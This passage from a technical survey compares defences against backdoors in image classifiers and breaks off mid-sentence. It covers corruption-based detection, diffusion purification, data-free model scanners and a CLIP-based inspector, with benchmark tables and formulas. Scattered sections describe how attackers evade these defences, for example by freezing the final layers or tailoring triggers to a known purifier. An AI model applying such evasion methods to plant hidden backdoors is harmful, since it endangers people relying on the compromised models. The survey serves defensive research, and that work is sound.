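Three other defences, STRIP, SCALE-UP and MeCa, rely on the opposite assumption, that the trigger dominates as the image degrades, so triggered inputs keep their label longer than clean ones. Only one of these assumptions can hold for a single image under one steadily increasing corruption, but experiments support both because the result depends on the trigger and the kind of corruption.

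### How wide the workable range is

In 2024, Yang, Jia and colleagues, in *SampDetox*, varied the amount of noise they added to images. They then removed the noise with a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy images back into clean-looking ones. These are averages for CIFAR-10 over five attacks whose triggers are nearly invisible:

| Noise steps | Clean accuracy | Triggered images given their true label | Attack success rate |
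|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 10.6% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 92.1% | 62.5% | 27.6% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 78.7% | 13.0% |
| 20 | 90.7% | 86.4% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 84.6% | 1.7% |
| 40 | 82.3% | 83.0% | 1.7% |

With 5 steps of noise, the trigger still works on more than a quarter of the images. With 20, it almost never works, and further noise only lowers accuracy. The range of workable noise levels is fairly wide here, in large part because the diffusion model denoises the images. When Yang, Jia and colleagues ran their full method without the denoising, clean accuracy fell to between 48% and 59%, depending on the attack.

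Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, did a similar test with blur on Imagenette, a set of ten classes of larger photographs. Their method, ZIP, averages the pixels in small squares and then restores the picture with a diffusion model. Each cell gives the share of triggered images that received their true label, followed by the attack success rate:

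| Trigger | 2-pixel squares | 4-pixel squares | 8-pixel squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 84.0% / 7.6% | 82.4% / 7.2% | 72.5% / 13.4% |
| Picture blended over the whole image | 63.5% / 26.1% | 78.4% / 8.4% | 67.1% / 7.7% |
| Patch that varies in place and appearance | 79.9% / 22.9% | 86.5% / 10.9% | 76.4% / 19.4% |

The best strength differs between triggers, and a defender doesn't know which trigger to expect. Attack success also rises again for both patches under the heaviest blur. Based on the kernel example in the previous section, this would be expected if the blur leaves too little detail in the images, but Shi and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

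### Tests that expect the trigger to last longer

STRIP blends the suspect image with $N$ clean images in turn and scores it by the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's probabilities:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_i^{(n)} \log_2 p_i^{(n)}$$

If a blended copy of the stickered stop sign gets probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%, its entropy is 0.22 bits. A blended copy of a clean sign might get 50%, 30% and 20%, which gives 1.49 bits. STRIP flags the image with low entropy, because a confident prediction that survives blending probably comes from a trigger. STRIP needs the model's output probabilities and clean images to blend in.

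SCALE-UP needs only the predicted labels. It multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors and scores the image by the share of copies that keep the original label. With five copies, an image that keeps its label in all of them scores 1 and looks suspicious, while one that keeps it in two scores 0.4. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *TED++* that this test has a weakness because pixel values can't exceed 255. If a trigger's pixels are at 240 and the background is at 100, tripling the values brings both to 255 and the trigger disappears.

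MeCa, the framework in *Mellivora Capensis*, covers a randomly placed patch of the image with an adversarial perturbation. It compares the model's probabilities before, $p$, and after, $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

MeCa treats low divergence as a sign of poisoning. Suppose the patch changes a clean stop sign's probabilities from (93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7%) to (60%, 25%, 15%), which gives a divergence of 0.30. If the stickered sign's probability of "speed limit 80" only falls from 98% to 95%, the divergence is about 0.01.

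MeCa uses this score to screen a training set before training a new model, not to check inputs to a deployed one. The scores of clean and poisoned images overlapped in its experiments, so MeCa selects only the images with the highest divergence, which are probably clean. It makes the model unlearn them and repeats the process until the model recognises little except the backdoor. The newly trained model had an average attack success rate of 0.53% over five attacks on CIFAR-10. The supporting theorem, which uses the same kernel model as the work on EBBA, is less convincing. It shows that triggered images resist perturbation as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones, but the experiments poisoned only 5% of the data.

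*Mellivora Capensis* also cites a defence called DBR, which rests on the opposite finding, that poisoned images are much more sensitive to transformations, and looks for images that react strongly to being rotated or skewed. In MeCa's comparison on CIFAR-10, DBR reduced attack success to 1.2% for a patch but left it at 98.5% for a blended picture. But it didn't do consistently better on patches, and on Imagenette it left the patch attack's success at 57.6%.

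Le and colleagues' results also suggest that neither assumption holds for every trigger. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, SCALE-UP had an AUROC of 0.90 for a patch, but only 0.30 for WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and 0.21 for an attack called Trojan. AUROCs this far below 0.5 mean that triggered images usually changed label more readily than clean ones. Reversing SCALE-UP's rule for the Trojan attack would have given an AUROC of 0.79, but a defender would have to know when to reverse it.

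### Which triggers give way first

*BBCaL* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Some attacks use the same trigger on every image, and others compute a trigger for each one. Adding noise to an image effectively makes it a slightly different image. A fixed trigger should still work on it, because the attacker designed that trigger to work on any image, but a trigger computed for the original image may no longer work.

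In an experiment on CIFAR-10, images with WaNet or ISSBA triggers, which vary with the image, lost the target label almost as soon as noise was added. As the noise increased, clean images lost their labels gradually, while predictions for images with a fixed patch or a fixed blended picture hardly changed. Under this kind of noise, image-specific triggers fit the assumption behind EBBA+, and fixed triggers fit the one behind STRIP. If a fixed trigger keeps working until the picture is unrecognisable, no amount of noise will restore the true label.

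Yang, Jia and colleagues found something different. They measured how much noise each triggered image could withstand by mixing it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon$$

In one example, the target label disappeared at $\eta = 0.072$ for WaNet's warp and 0.075 for a fixed patch, so the two were about equally robust. For SIG, which puts a wave pattern over the whole image, the label disappeared at 0.432. Across ten attacks, with 200 images for each, the triggers that withstood the most noise were also the most visible.

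Differences in how the noise is added may explain part of this disagreement. Hu and colleagues keep the image at full strength when they add noise, whereas this formula also fades the image, including the trigger. In the kernel model, noise alone doesn't reliably weaken a fixed trigger, but fading changes the trigger itself.

Trigger size probably matters too. *Lite-BD* tested the SampDetox method against a patch with four times the area of the one in the original tests. Attack success stayed at 98.8%, compared with 2.1% for the smaller patch. *Lite-BD* suggests that the diffusion model may have reconstructed the larger patch along with the rest of the picture.

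Source-specific backdoors should be easier to break by corruption, since they need features of the source class as well as the trigger. That fits Le and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where STRIP and SCALE-UP had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.60 on two source-specific attacks. EBBA+ might do better on these attacks, but a low score for STRIP doesn't show that corruption would restore the true label.

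### Comparing several corruptions

TeCo, a detector from 2023, works without assuming that triggers are strong or weak. It applies many kinds of corruption at increasing severity, records the severity at which each one first changes the label, and measures how much those severities vary. Clean images tend to withstand different corruptions about equally well, while triggered images may withstand some at much higher severity than others.

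For example, the predicted label for a clean sign might change at severities of 3, 3, 4 and 3 under four kinds of corruption, and the label for a stickered sign at 1, 5, 2 and 5. Both average 3.25, so comparing averages would miss the trigger, but the standard deviations differ, at 0.43 and 1.79.

Results from Yang, Jia and colleagues show how uneven this resistance can be. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 after three simple transformations, without any restoration:

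| Trigger | Heavy noise | Shrinking and padding | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 5.4% | 8.4% | 18.2% |
| SIG wave pattern | 91.3% | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| Blended picture | 25.8% | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| WaNet warp | 5.5% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Blur is the most effective transformation against the wave pattern and the least effective against the patch. Noise works well on the patch and the warp but barely affects the wave pattern, so a version of EBBA+ that used only noise could miss an attack that blur would expose. Clean accuracy after these transformations was only 56% to 73%, so a defender would not want to apply them to every image without restoration.

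If the WaNet trigger in this table had equally low resistance to every other corruption, TeCo would be poor at detecting it, because the severities would hardly vary. TeCo is also slow, since testing 15 corruptions at five strengths might take up to 75 passes through the model for each image. Hu and colleagues criticise corruption-based detection for needing this much computation.

### Restoring the picture after corruption

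Purification methods corrupt an image, restore it and give it to the suspect model. They show how often a defender can recover the true label.

ZIP uses the blurred image to guide the diffusion model, so the result stays close to the original. On CIFAR-10 it also uses a greyscale version of the image. It needs a pretrained diffusion model but no clean samples from the task.

SampDetox first adds light noise to the whole image and removes it, which breaks most faint triggers. In its second stage, it compares the result with the original pixel by pixel, adds heavier noise where the difference is large, and restores the image again. A visible trigger tends to change more than its surroundings because the diffusion model has learned only from clean images. On the wave pattern, the first stage alone left attack success at 92.3%, and both stages together reduced it to 11.0%.

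*Lite-BD* compared ten transformations on 100 CIFAR-10 images under five attacks and found that shrinking and then enlarging an image reduced attack success the most. Blurring followed by sharpening came second. The finished method enlarges the image with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail. If the predicted label doesn't change, Lite-BD removes one band of spatial frequencies at a time, such as the fine detail, until it does. If the label never changes, Lite-BD treats the image as clean and returns the original.

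The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results from each method's own paper, averaged over three attacks for ZIP and ten for the others.

| Method | What it needs | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success, before and after | Triggered images given their true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | A pretrained diffusion model | 82.6%, 77.2% | 99.6%, 5.9% | 72.5% |
| SampDetox | A diffusion model suited to the task's images | 90.9%, 88.6% | 97.9%, 3.6% | 84.2% |
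| Lite-BD | A super-resolution network trained on unrelated images | 93.3%, 88.2% | 99.9%, 7.2% | 82.1% |

SampDetox has the best of these figures, but the comparison in *Lite-BD* had very different results. There, attack success on CIFAR-10 was still 40.4% with ZIP and 29.4% with SampDetox. On GTSRB, 78.3% of triggered signs were classified correctly with SampDetox and 68.0% with the main version of Lite-BD, although Lite-BD had the lower attack success rate. *Lite-BD* notes that the two diffusion-based methods had an advantage in these tests because their diffusion models were trained on the evaluation datasets.

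The attack success rate reported for ZIP overstates how often the attack still works. For the patch attack on GTSRB, Shi and colleagues report that 96.03% of purified images got their true label and 6.19% got the target label. These add up to more than 100%, so the second figure must include images that truly belong to the target class. Without a defence, the model gave 5.70% of triggered signs their true label, which is probably that class's share of the test set, so nearly all of the 6.19% could be correct predictions.

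The running times conflict as well:

| Method | Seconds per image, *SampDetox* | Seconds per image, *Lite-BD* |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 0.35 | 1.70 |
| SampDetox | 0.07 | 6.17 |
| Lite-BD | not tested | 0.05 |

The *SampDetox* figures are for accelerated versions that skip many of the diffusion steps. Without skipping, SampDetox took 0.50 seconds and ZIP took 13.9 seconds. The two papers report opposite results for which method is faster, so the settings and hardware must matter a lot. Shi and colleagues report that processing many small images together as tiles made ZIP 33 times faster, which would suit a batch of uploaded photographs better than a car's camera. At any of these speeds, a camera producing 30 images a second would need faster hardware or a way to check only some of the images.

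### Triggers that survive processing

A trigger spread over the whole picture is hard to remove without damaging the picture. After SampDetox, only 65.1% of images with the wave pattern received their true label, compared with 90.2% of images with the patch. In the same tests, the masking method in *Mask and Restore*, which relies on the trigger covering a limited area, left attack success at 96.7% for the wave pattern. In Lite-BD, shrinking and enlarging the image left attack success at 95.3% for the wave pattern and 94.4% for another attack that uses a smooth pattern. Adding the frequency filters reduced these figures to 22.6% and 11.1%.

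Attackers can also prepare a trigger for a particular defence. Shi and colleagues tested two attacks in which the attacker knew exactly how ZIP would process the images. The attacks succeeded 79.9% and 75.2% of the time when the defender used the expected processing, but 18.5% and 28.8% of the time when the defender used blur alone. Varying the corruption unpredictably should therefore make EBBA+ harder to evade, though it would also make its scores harder to compare with a fixed threshold.

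Restoration adds another difficulty when the trigger consists of ordinary picture content. A diffusion model restores pictures to look natural, so it may leave a natural-looking object in place, or even repair it after the corruption has damaged it. Yang, Jia and colleagues tested such an attack on CIFAR-10. SampDetox cut attack success from 90.2% to 37.3%, but the classifier labelled only 38.5% of the triggered images correctly. EBBA+ doesn't need a restoration step, so it avoids this problem, but the classifier then has to recognise the damaged picture.

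### Small pictures and fine detail

A model's tolerance for corrupted images depends on what it has to recognise. Shi and colleagues' blur, without restoration, reduced average clean accuracy from 82.6% to 52.0% on CIFAR-10 but only from 96.7% to 93.6% on GTSRB. Both datasets have 32-by-32-pixel images, so size alone can't explain the difference. Traffic signs have bold shapes and colours, which probably survive blur better than the outline of a cat or a dog.

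Textures are harder still, because corruption removes the fine detail that often identifies the class. On a texture dataset with a patch attack, Yang, Jia and colleagues found that blur reduced clean accuracy from 65.4% to 33.2%, while SampDetox kept it at 57.5%. A medical classifier that relies on faint marks in a scan might have the same problem, and its owner would find it harder to get a suitable diffusion model.

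Restoration can reduce clean accuracy if the model used for it has had little training on the kind of image being restored. On photographs of faces, SampDetox with a diffusion model trained on general images reduced clean accuracy from 94.4% to 55.5%. Fine-tuning the diffusion model on faces raised accuracy to 88.6%. Attack success was below 2% in both cases, so measuring it alone would have missed the loss of accuracy.

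### Clean images near a class boundary

Some clean images change label after very little corruption because their top label has only a small lead over the runner-up. Suppose blur reduces this lead by a normally distributed amount with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. An image that starts with a lead of 5 has a 0.1% chance of changing label, while one that starts with a lead of 1 has an 84% chance.

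A test that uses only labels can't determine why a label changed. The energy score $T$ from the previous section provides more information. The uncertain image would typically score about 2, well below the threshold of 4 in that example. This comparison works only if corruption affects uncertain images about as much as confident ones, which may not be true of small or distant signs.

This problem can arise repeatedly in Lite-BD, because it checks for a changed label after each frequency filter. If each of ten filters had an independent 2% chance of changing a clean image's label, 18% of clean images would have their label changed at least once. This may help explain why Lite-BD's clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, fell from 93.7% to 73.4%. Its super-resolution networks, which were trained on very different pictures, could also have contributed to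 the drop.

### Recent detectors and their clean data

Hu and colleagues base a detector, BBCaL, on their finding about noise. It makes seven increasingly noisy copies of an image and records the noise level at which the predicted label first changes. An early change suggests an image-specific trigger and a late one suggests a fixed trigger, so BBCaL flags both and accepts the images in between. It needs only the predicted labels and no clean images.

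BBCaL's average AUROC over nine attacks was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on both GTSRB and a subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of triggered images, but its precision was 0.80, so 20% of the images it flagged were clean. If half the test images were triggered, it flagged roughly a quarter of the clean ones. Using both ends of the scale probably contributes to these false positives, since uncertain clean images change label early and very confident ones change late. BBCaL can reject inputs but not correct them, because it doesn't suggest a replacement label.

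Le and colleagues' TED++ doesn't corrupt the image. At each layer of the network, it sorts a small set of clean images by how close their features are to those of the suspect image, and finds how far down the list the first image of the predicted class appears. A clean stop sign should have other stop signs nearby at every layer. One with a sticker may start near the stop signs and move towards "speed limit 80" in later layers. If even the nearest image of the predicted class is unusually far away, TED++ assigns the worst possible rank. It flags the image if the sequence of ranks differs too much from those of clean images.

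Hu and colleagues and Le and colleagues both compared their detectors with STRIP and SCALE-UP, using nine attacks each. The sets of attacks overlap but are not the same, so the averages below are comparable only within each paper:

| Detector | Source of results | Clean task images needed | AUROC on CIFAR-10 | AUROC on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBCaL | Hu and colleagues | None | 0.91 | 0.84 |
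| STRIP | Hu and colleagues | Images to blend in | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| SCALE-UP | Hu and colleagues | None | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| TED++ | Le and colleagues | Five per class | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| STRIP | Le and colleagues | Images to blend in | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| SCALE-UP | Le and colleagues | None | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Individual results differ much more than the averages. For a patch attack on CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC is 0.98 in Hu and colleagues' tests and 0.64 in Le and colleagues'. For WaNet on GTSRB, SCALE-UP's AUROC is 0.86 in Hu and colleagues' tests and 0.30 in Le and colleagues'. The same assumption about corruption can apparently hold or fail for nominally the same attack, depending on how the researchers set up the attack.

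TED++ is the most accurate of these detectors, but it needs the model's internal features and at least two clean images from each class. With only two images per class, its average AUROC was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on GTSRB. When 40% of the classes had no clean images, an adapted version reached 0.88 and 0.87. Someone with a traffic-sign model could photograph two examples of each sign in an afternoon and would then have little reason to rely on corruption alone. EBBA+ is more useful to a customer of a hosted model, who can't see its internal features, or to someone whose task images are private.

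## Other model detectors that need no clean task data

Most papers on model detection compare their results with Neural Cleanse (2019). For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that makes the model assign that label to clean images of every other class. It adjusts both the patch and the mask that places it, and penalises large masks. The attacker's target label should need only a small patch, because the model already responds to the attacker's trigger, so an unusually small mask suggests a backdoor.

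This search needs clean task samples to alter, and it works best when the trigger is a patch that works on any image. *FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on GTSRB, where it detected every model with a patch trigger that worked on all classes, but only 51% of models with a photo filter as the trigger and 21% of those with a source-specific patch.

Some later detectors replace the clean samples with substitutes such as an artificial image, artificial features or random numbers. Another uses no input and examines only the model's weights.

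### Searching for an extreme input

MM-BD's search for an extreme input starts from random noise. The score for class $c$ is the largest margin over its nearest rival:

$$r_c = \max_x \left[ f_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} f_k(x) \right]$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the logit for class $c$. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) runs the search from 30 random starting images and keeps the largest margin. The input that produces this margin doesn't have to resemble a real picture.

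They expect the target label to have an extreme margin because the poisoned images all share one pattern, while genuine images of a class vary. The network overfits to the repeated pattern, which raises the target's logit and lowers the others. A linear classifier shows how strong the pattern has to be. Suppose a clean stop sign $x$ gets its correct label $s$ by a margin of at least $\tau$, and adding the trigger $v$ makes the target $t$ win by at least $\tau$:

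$$(\mathbf{w}_s - \mathbf{w}_t)^\top x \ge \tau \qquad (\mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_s)^\top (x + v) \ge \tau$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$(\mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_s)^\top v \ge 2\tau$$

If $\tau$ is 3, the trigger has to contribute at least 6, to cancel the stop sign's lead of 3 and give the target class a lead of 3. This argument covers only the target's lead over the source class, and deep networks aren't linear, so it is more of an explanation than a proof.

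To decide whether the largest margin is an outlier, MM-BD fits a gamma distribution to the margins of all the other classes. If $H_0(r_{\max})$ is the probability that a margin drawn from this distribution is below the largest one, and there are $K$ classes, the p-value is

$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

MM-BD reports a backdoor if $p$ is below 0.05. It uses this threshold for every model, so the defender needs no other models for comparison. The exponent adjusts $p$ for the number of classes, which a fixed cut-off on an anomaly index does not do. If $H_0(r_{\max})$ is 0.999, $p$ is 0.009 with 10 classes and 0.094 with 100, so the same margin would raise an alarm only in the 10-class model.

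The detector still needs enough harmless classes to fit the distribution, and it works only if the backdoor has few target labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a severely imbalanced training set may cause false alarms, as may a class whose images are all very alike, which they describe as having an "intrinsic" backdoor. They consider distinguishing intrinsic backdoors from planted ones an open problem.

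### Probing the later layers

FreeEagle starts from an observation close to the one behind EBBA. Fu and colleagues argue that, on clean images, a backdoored model gives the target label more probability than other wrong labels. The difference can be as small as 0.01 against 0.00001. They also say the effect varies across real images, because some show their class more clearly than others. Their argument supports EBBA's premise, but the variation suggests that EBBA may need many images to average it out.

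Fu and colleagues replace the images with artificial features. They cut the network at an intermediate layer, such as the eighth layer of VGG-16, a common image classifier. For each class $c$, they search for a list of numbers $h$ that makes the class as probable as possible when fed into the remaining layers:

$$h_c = \arg\min_h \left[ -\log p_c(h) + 0.005 \lVert h \rVert_2 \right]$$

The second term keeps the numbers small. FreeEagle then records the probabilities that $h_c$ gives to all the other classes. Averaging these for each label over the artificial features of the other classes gives a score $v_t$, which should be high for a target label. The model's score compares the highest $v_t$ with the first and third quartiles of all of them:

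$$M = \frac{\max(v) - Q_3}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

For example, five signs might have scores of 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.005 and 0.030. The quartiles are 0.003 and 0.005, so $M$ is 12.5.

Classes that look alike complicate this. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, "cat" has a fairly high score because dogs resemble cats. A weak backdoor may raise a second label to about the same level, giving scores such as 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.028 and 0.030. The third quartile is then 0.028 and $M$ drops to 0.08. FreeEagle therefore treats an unusually low $M$ as suspicious too. It measures how far $M$ is from its usual value in clean models, which Fu and colleagues set at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones.

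FreeEagle examines every pair of classes, which helps with source-specific backdoors. This table gives the share of backdoored models it detected, with false positive rates of 1% to 5%:

| Dataset and network | Patch | Blended picture | Photo filter | Source-specific patch | Source-specific blend | Source-specific filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 99% | 99% | 100% | 89% | 76% | 84% |
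| ImageNet-R (20 classes), ResNet-50 | 99% | 86% | 99% | 74% | 73% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 98% | 73% | 85% | 71% | 72% | 74% |
| MNIST digits, small network | 97% | 81% | 79% | 78% | 70% | 72% |

The ordinary attacks altered 20% of the training set, and the source-specific ones put the trigger on half the images in each source class. These are high poisoning rates, and lower ones would probably be harder to detect.

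Head Random Probing, or HTell, dispenses with the search. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, feed random vectors into the network's head, the last few layers that turn features into labels. They argue that a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that belongs to the target label, so random points fall into it more often. For most networks, the score for class $i$ is its average probability over $N$ vectors:

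$$r_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,i}$$

HTell flags the model if the highest class score exceeds a threshold, and names that class as the target. This is much like EBBA's averaging of label energies, except that EBBA feeds an image to the network's input and HTell feeds in noise near the end.

For one architecture, HTell instead scores each class by the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. Suppose one class gets a probability of 0.1 on all of 100 vectors, while another gets 1 on ten of them and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.1, but the first class scores 1 and the second scores 3.2, so HTell can detect a class that responds strongly to only a few vectors.

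The noise has to suit the network. For most networks whose features are never negative, HTell draws the noise uniformly between 0 and 1. For networks whose features can be negative, it uses a normal distribution centred on zero. On EfficientNet, which needs the normal distribution, using uniform noise reduced detection from 96.8% to 62.5%.

The main test of HTell covered 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet. The triggers included patches, blended pictures, warps and patterns computed for each image. HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored models, with a false positive rate of 2.11%, and took about 13 milliseconds per model. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, it detected all 48 patch backdoors at 10% poisoning and 43 of 48 at 1%.

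### Reading the final layer's weights

DFBScanner, from *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, checks a model for backdoors without running it. The paper has the same lead author as HTell. Yu and colleagues predict from a gradient analysis that training on triggered images increases the target label's weights. An obvious test is therefore to look for the class with the largest average weight, as an earlier detector called DQ does. In their tests, DQ found every backdoor in GoogLeNet models trained on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but failed on several other networks.

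DFBScanner computes up to 62 indicators for each class, apparently because a network can favour the target label in several ways. It can increase all the weights for that label, adjust only the few that respond to the trigger, or raise the label's bias. The indicators include the average weight, the length of the weight vector, the bias, and how much the vector's direction differs from those of other classes. For each combination of dataset and architecture, the developers select the indicators that work best and average them into one score per class.

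DFBScanner then compares the whole list of class scores, $s$, with the average list from clean models, $\bar{s}$, using cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(s,\bar{s}) = \frac{\sum_i s_i \bar{s}_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \bar{s}_i^2}}$$

Suppose the clean average for five signs is (0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5). A clean model with scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4) has a similarity of 0.99 to that average. A backdoored model with scores of (0.4, 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3) has a similarity of 0.85, so a threshold of 0.95 would separate them. The backdoored model's highest score is for the second label, so that label is the suspected target.

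DFBScanner detected 97.22% of 4,320 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4.19% of 382 clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. Its weakest results were on CIFAR-10, where it detected 80% of backdoors in VGG-16 and 66% in CNN6, a small network. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the several fully connected layers at the end of these networks, which spread out the anomaly and leave less of it in the last layer.

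Comparing a model with clean ones also helps when every class is a target. DFBScanner detected all 120 models with all-to-all backdoors. A variant of HTell that uses the same kind of comparison detected 693 of 700, with 8 false alarms on 210 tests of clean models. These trained networks evidently differed from clean ones, although in the kernel model's limiting case a full-target attack leaves the same label probabilities as a clean model. The attacks used one trigger for all classes, so the results don't show that either detector would catch SFIBA or FFCBA. The HTell variant can't name the target label, but it also detected 86 of 88 clean-label backdoors, with 3 false alarms on 30 clean models.

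Both detectors depend on the backdoor leaving traces near the end of the network. An attacker can prevent this by training a clean model, freezing its last layers and then planting the backdoor in the earlier ones. Against this attack, HTell detected only 10.7% of backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB, and DFBScanner did about as badly. Probing one block earlier raised HTell's detection rates to 92.1% and 89.3%, but an attacker who expected that could presumably freeze the earlier block too.

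### Where the thresholds come from

These detectors inspect a model without task data, but most need task data beforehand to set their thresholds. HTell uses 85 clean and 485 backdoored models trained for this purpose, and DFBScanner uses 160 clean and 864 backdoored ones. Fu and colleagues set FreeEagle's threshold using 30% of the models they had trained for each experiment. In each case, the calibration models were trained on the same datasets as the test models.

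A sharing platform could do this for common public datasets, but the buyer of a medical classifier trained on private scans could not, and might have to use a threshold from another task. MM-BD has less of this problem because its threshold is a fixed probability.

A platform with many similar models could also compare them with one another. Yu and colleagues tried this with DFBScanner by mixing three backdoored models in with the clean ones for each combination of dataset and architecture. They looked for models unlike the rest and found 51 of the 54 backdoored ones, with no false alarms. This works only if most of the collection is clean, and it doesn't help someone with a single model.

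### Results that depend on the test models

HTell's developers also ran MM-BD and FreeEagle on a smaller set of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models, after retuning their thresholds. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 31.9% / 26.0% | 40.4% / 15.4% | 20.0% / 15.9% |
| FreeEagle | 25.7% / 16.9% | 43.8% / 12.1% | 15.7% / 6.8% |
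| HTell | 98.1% / 3.9% | 99.1% / 1.1% | 99.3% / 0% |

FreeEagle did far worse in these tests than in its own paper. The tests used many more network architectures and, for ordinary attacks, half as much poison, which could explain some of the difference.

MM-BD's results are more puzzling. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it detected 82% of patch backdoors in ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 0.1% poisoning. In the HTell tests, which also used patches and the same architecture and dataset, it detected 5 of 16 backdoors with 1% poisoning and only 1 of 16 with 10%. More poison should have made detection easier. Two of MM-BD's developers worked on the study by Yang and colleagues, so they may have run it more effectively. That study also trained its models for 100 passes through the data, while the HTell benchmark's default was 50 passes with a different optimiser. MM-BD relies on overfitting,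 so lighter training might have weakened its signal.

HTell's figures may similarly depend on its benchmark. Its developers calibrated it for each architecture and acknowledge that configuring it for a new one can be difficult.

### Images from outside the task

CLIP-Inspector and TRODO use unrelated images, as EBBA does, but they alter the images before looking at the model's response.

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) examines classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. A company can adapt CLIP to its own classes by training a small extra network that adjusts each class description to suit the image. An outside supplier who does this training can hide a backdoor in the small network and leave CLIP's image and text encoders unchanged, so detectors that inspect the encoders find nothing wrong.

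For each class, CLIP-Inspector searches for one faint pattern $\delta$ that makes the model give that label to a whole set $D$ of unrelated images:

$$\delta_c = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le 4/255} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left[ f_c(x+\delta) - \max_{k \neq c} f_k(x+\delta) \right]$$

Under this limit, no colour value changes by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The expression in brackets is the margin that MM-BD uses, but here a single pattern has to work on many real pictures. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest trigger that works, while CLIP-Inspector fixes the maximum strength and measures how well the best pattern works.

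The defender tests each pattern on more unrelated images. Each class's score rises with its pattern's success rate and falls with the loss during the search, both measured in standard deviations from the average class. CLIP-Inspector reports a backdoor if the highest score is at least 2 standard deviations above the mean. In a test on four datasets with the BadCLIP attack, the reconstructed patterns worked on 91% of images for the true target and 4.6% for other classes.

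Jindal and colleagues tested 10 clean and 40 backdoored models, covering ten datasets and four attacks. With 1,000 images from Open Images, a public photograph collection, CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, missing two backdoors and raising one false alarm. Its AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. The defender searched at most 50 candidate labels per model, and the true target was always among them, so a model with hundreds of classes would require a longer search or a good guess about which labels to include.

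The reconstructed patterns were 5–10% less successful with 500 images than with 1,000, and 50–60% less successful with 100. All three errors were on datasets whose classes were hard for the models to tell apart, such as aircraft types and textures.

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, introduced TRODO, which looks for blind spots, regions where a backdoored classifier mistakes unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones. TRODO makes small changes to unrelated images so that they look more familiar to the classifier, and scores the model by how much their familiarity increases. The increase should be larger for a backdoored model. For example, a small change might raise the top probability for a picture of a sofa from 0.4 to 0.95 in a backdoored traffic-sign model, but only to 0.6 in a clean one. The score doesn't compare labels, so TRODO makes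 no assumption about how many targets there are. It also works on backdoored models that have had adversarial training, which makes a classifier more resistant to small changes.

EBBA uses its images to find a label that the model already favours, so it misses a backdoor that has no effect until the trigger appears. CLIP-Inspector uses images as backgrounds for a possible trigger, so it could catch that kind of backdoor if a faint pattern can activate it. TRODO uses them as starting points in its search for a blind spot. CLIP-Inspector and TRODO must calculate which pixel changes would have the most effect, and in practice this requires the model's weights, which EBBA doesn't need. CLIP-Inspector also needs much more computation than EBBA. With 1,000 images and 50 classes, its search takes 50,000 forward and backward passes through the model, while EBBA would take 1,000 forward passes.

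### What a few clean samples add

Yang and colleagues' class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) adds a small clean set to an existing detector. Their main example is MM-BD. CSO therefore gives a rough measure of what a detector loses without clean data.

A class can have a large margin because of its genuine features, a trigger, or both. For example, a linear classifier might have three features: one typical of stop signs, one typical of "speed limit 80" signs, and the trigger sticker. Its weights are (4, 0, 0) for "stop" and (0, 3, 2) for the target, "speed limit 80". For an input of length 1, the highest possible logit is the length of the weight vector, which is 4 for "stop" and about 3.6 for "speed limit 80", so the target doesn't stand out. If the search for each class can't use that class's own genuine feature, the highest logits fall to 0 and 2, which makes the target obvious.

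In a deep network, CSO uses the clean images to learn which internal features identify each class. It then changes MM-BD's search for class $t$ to

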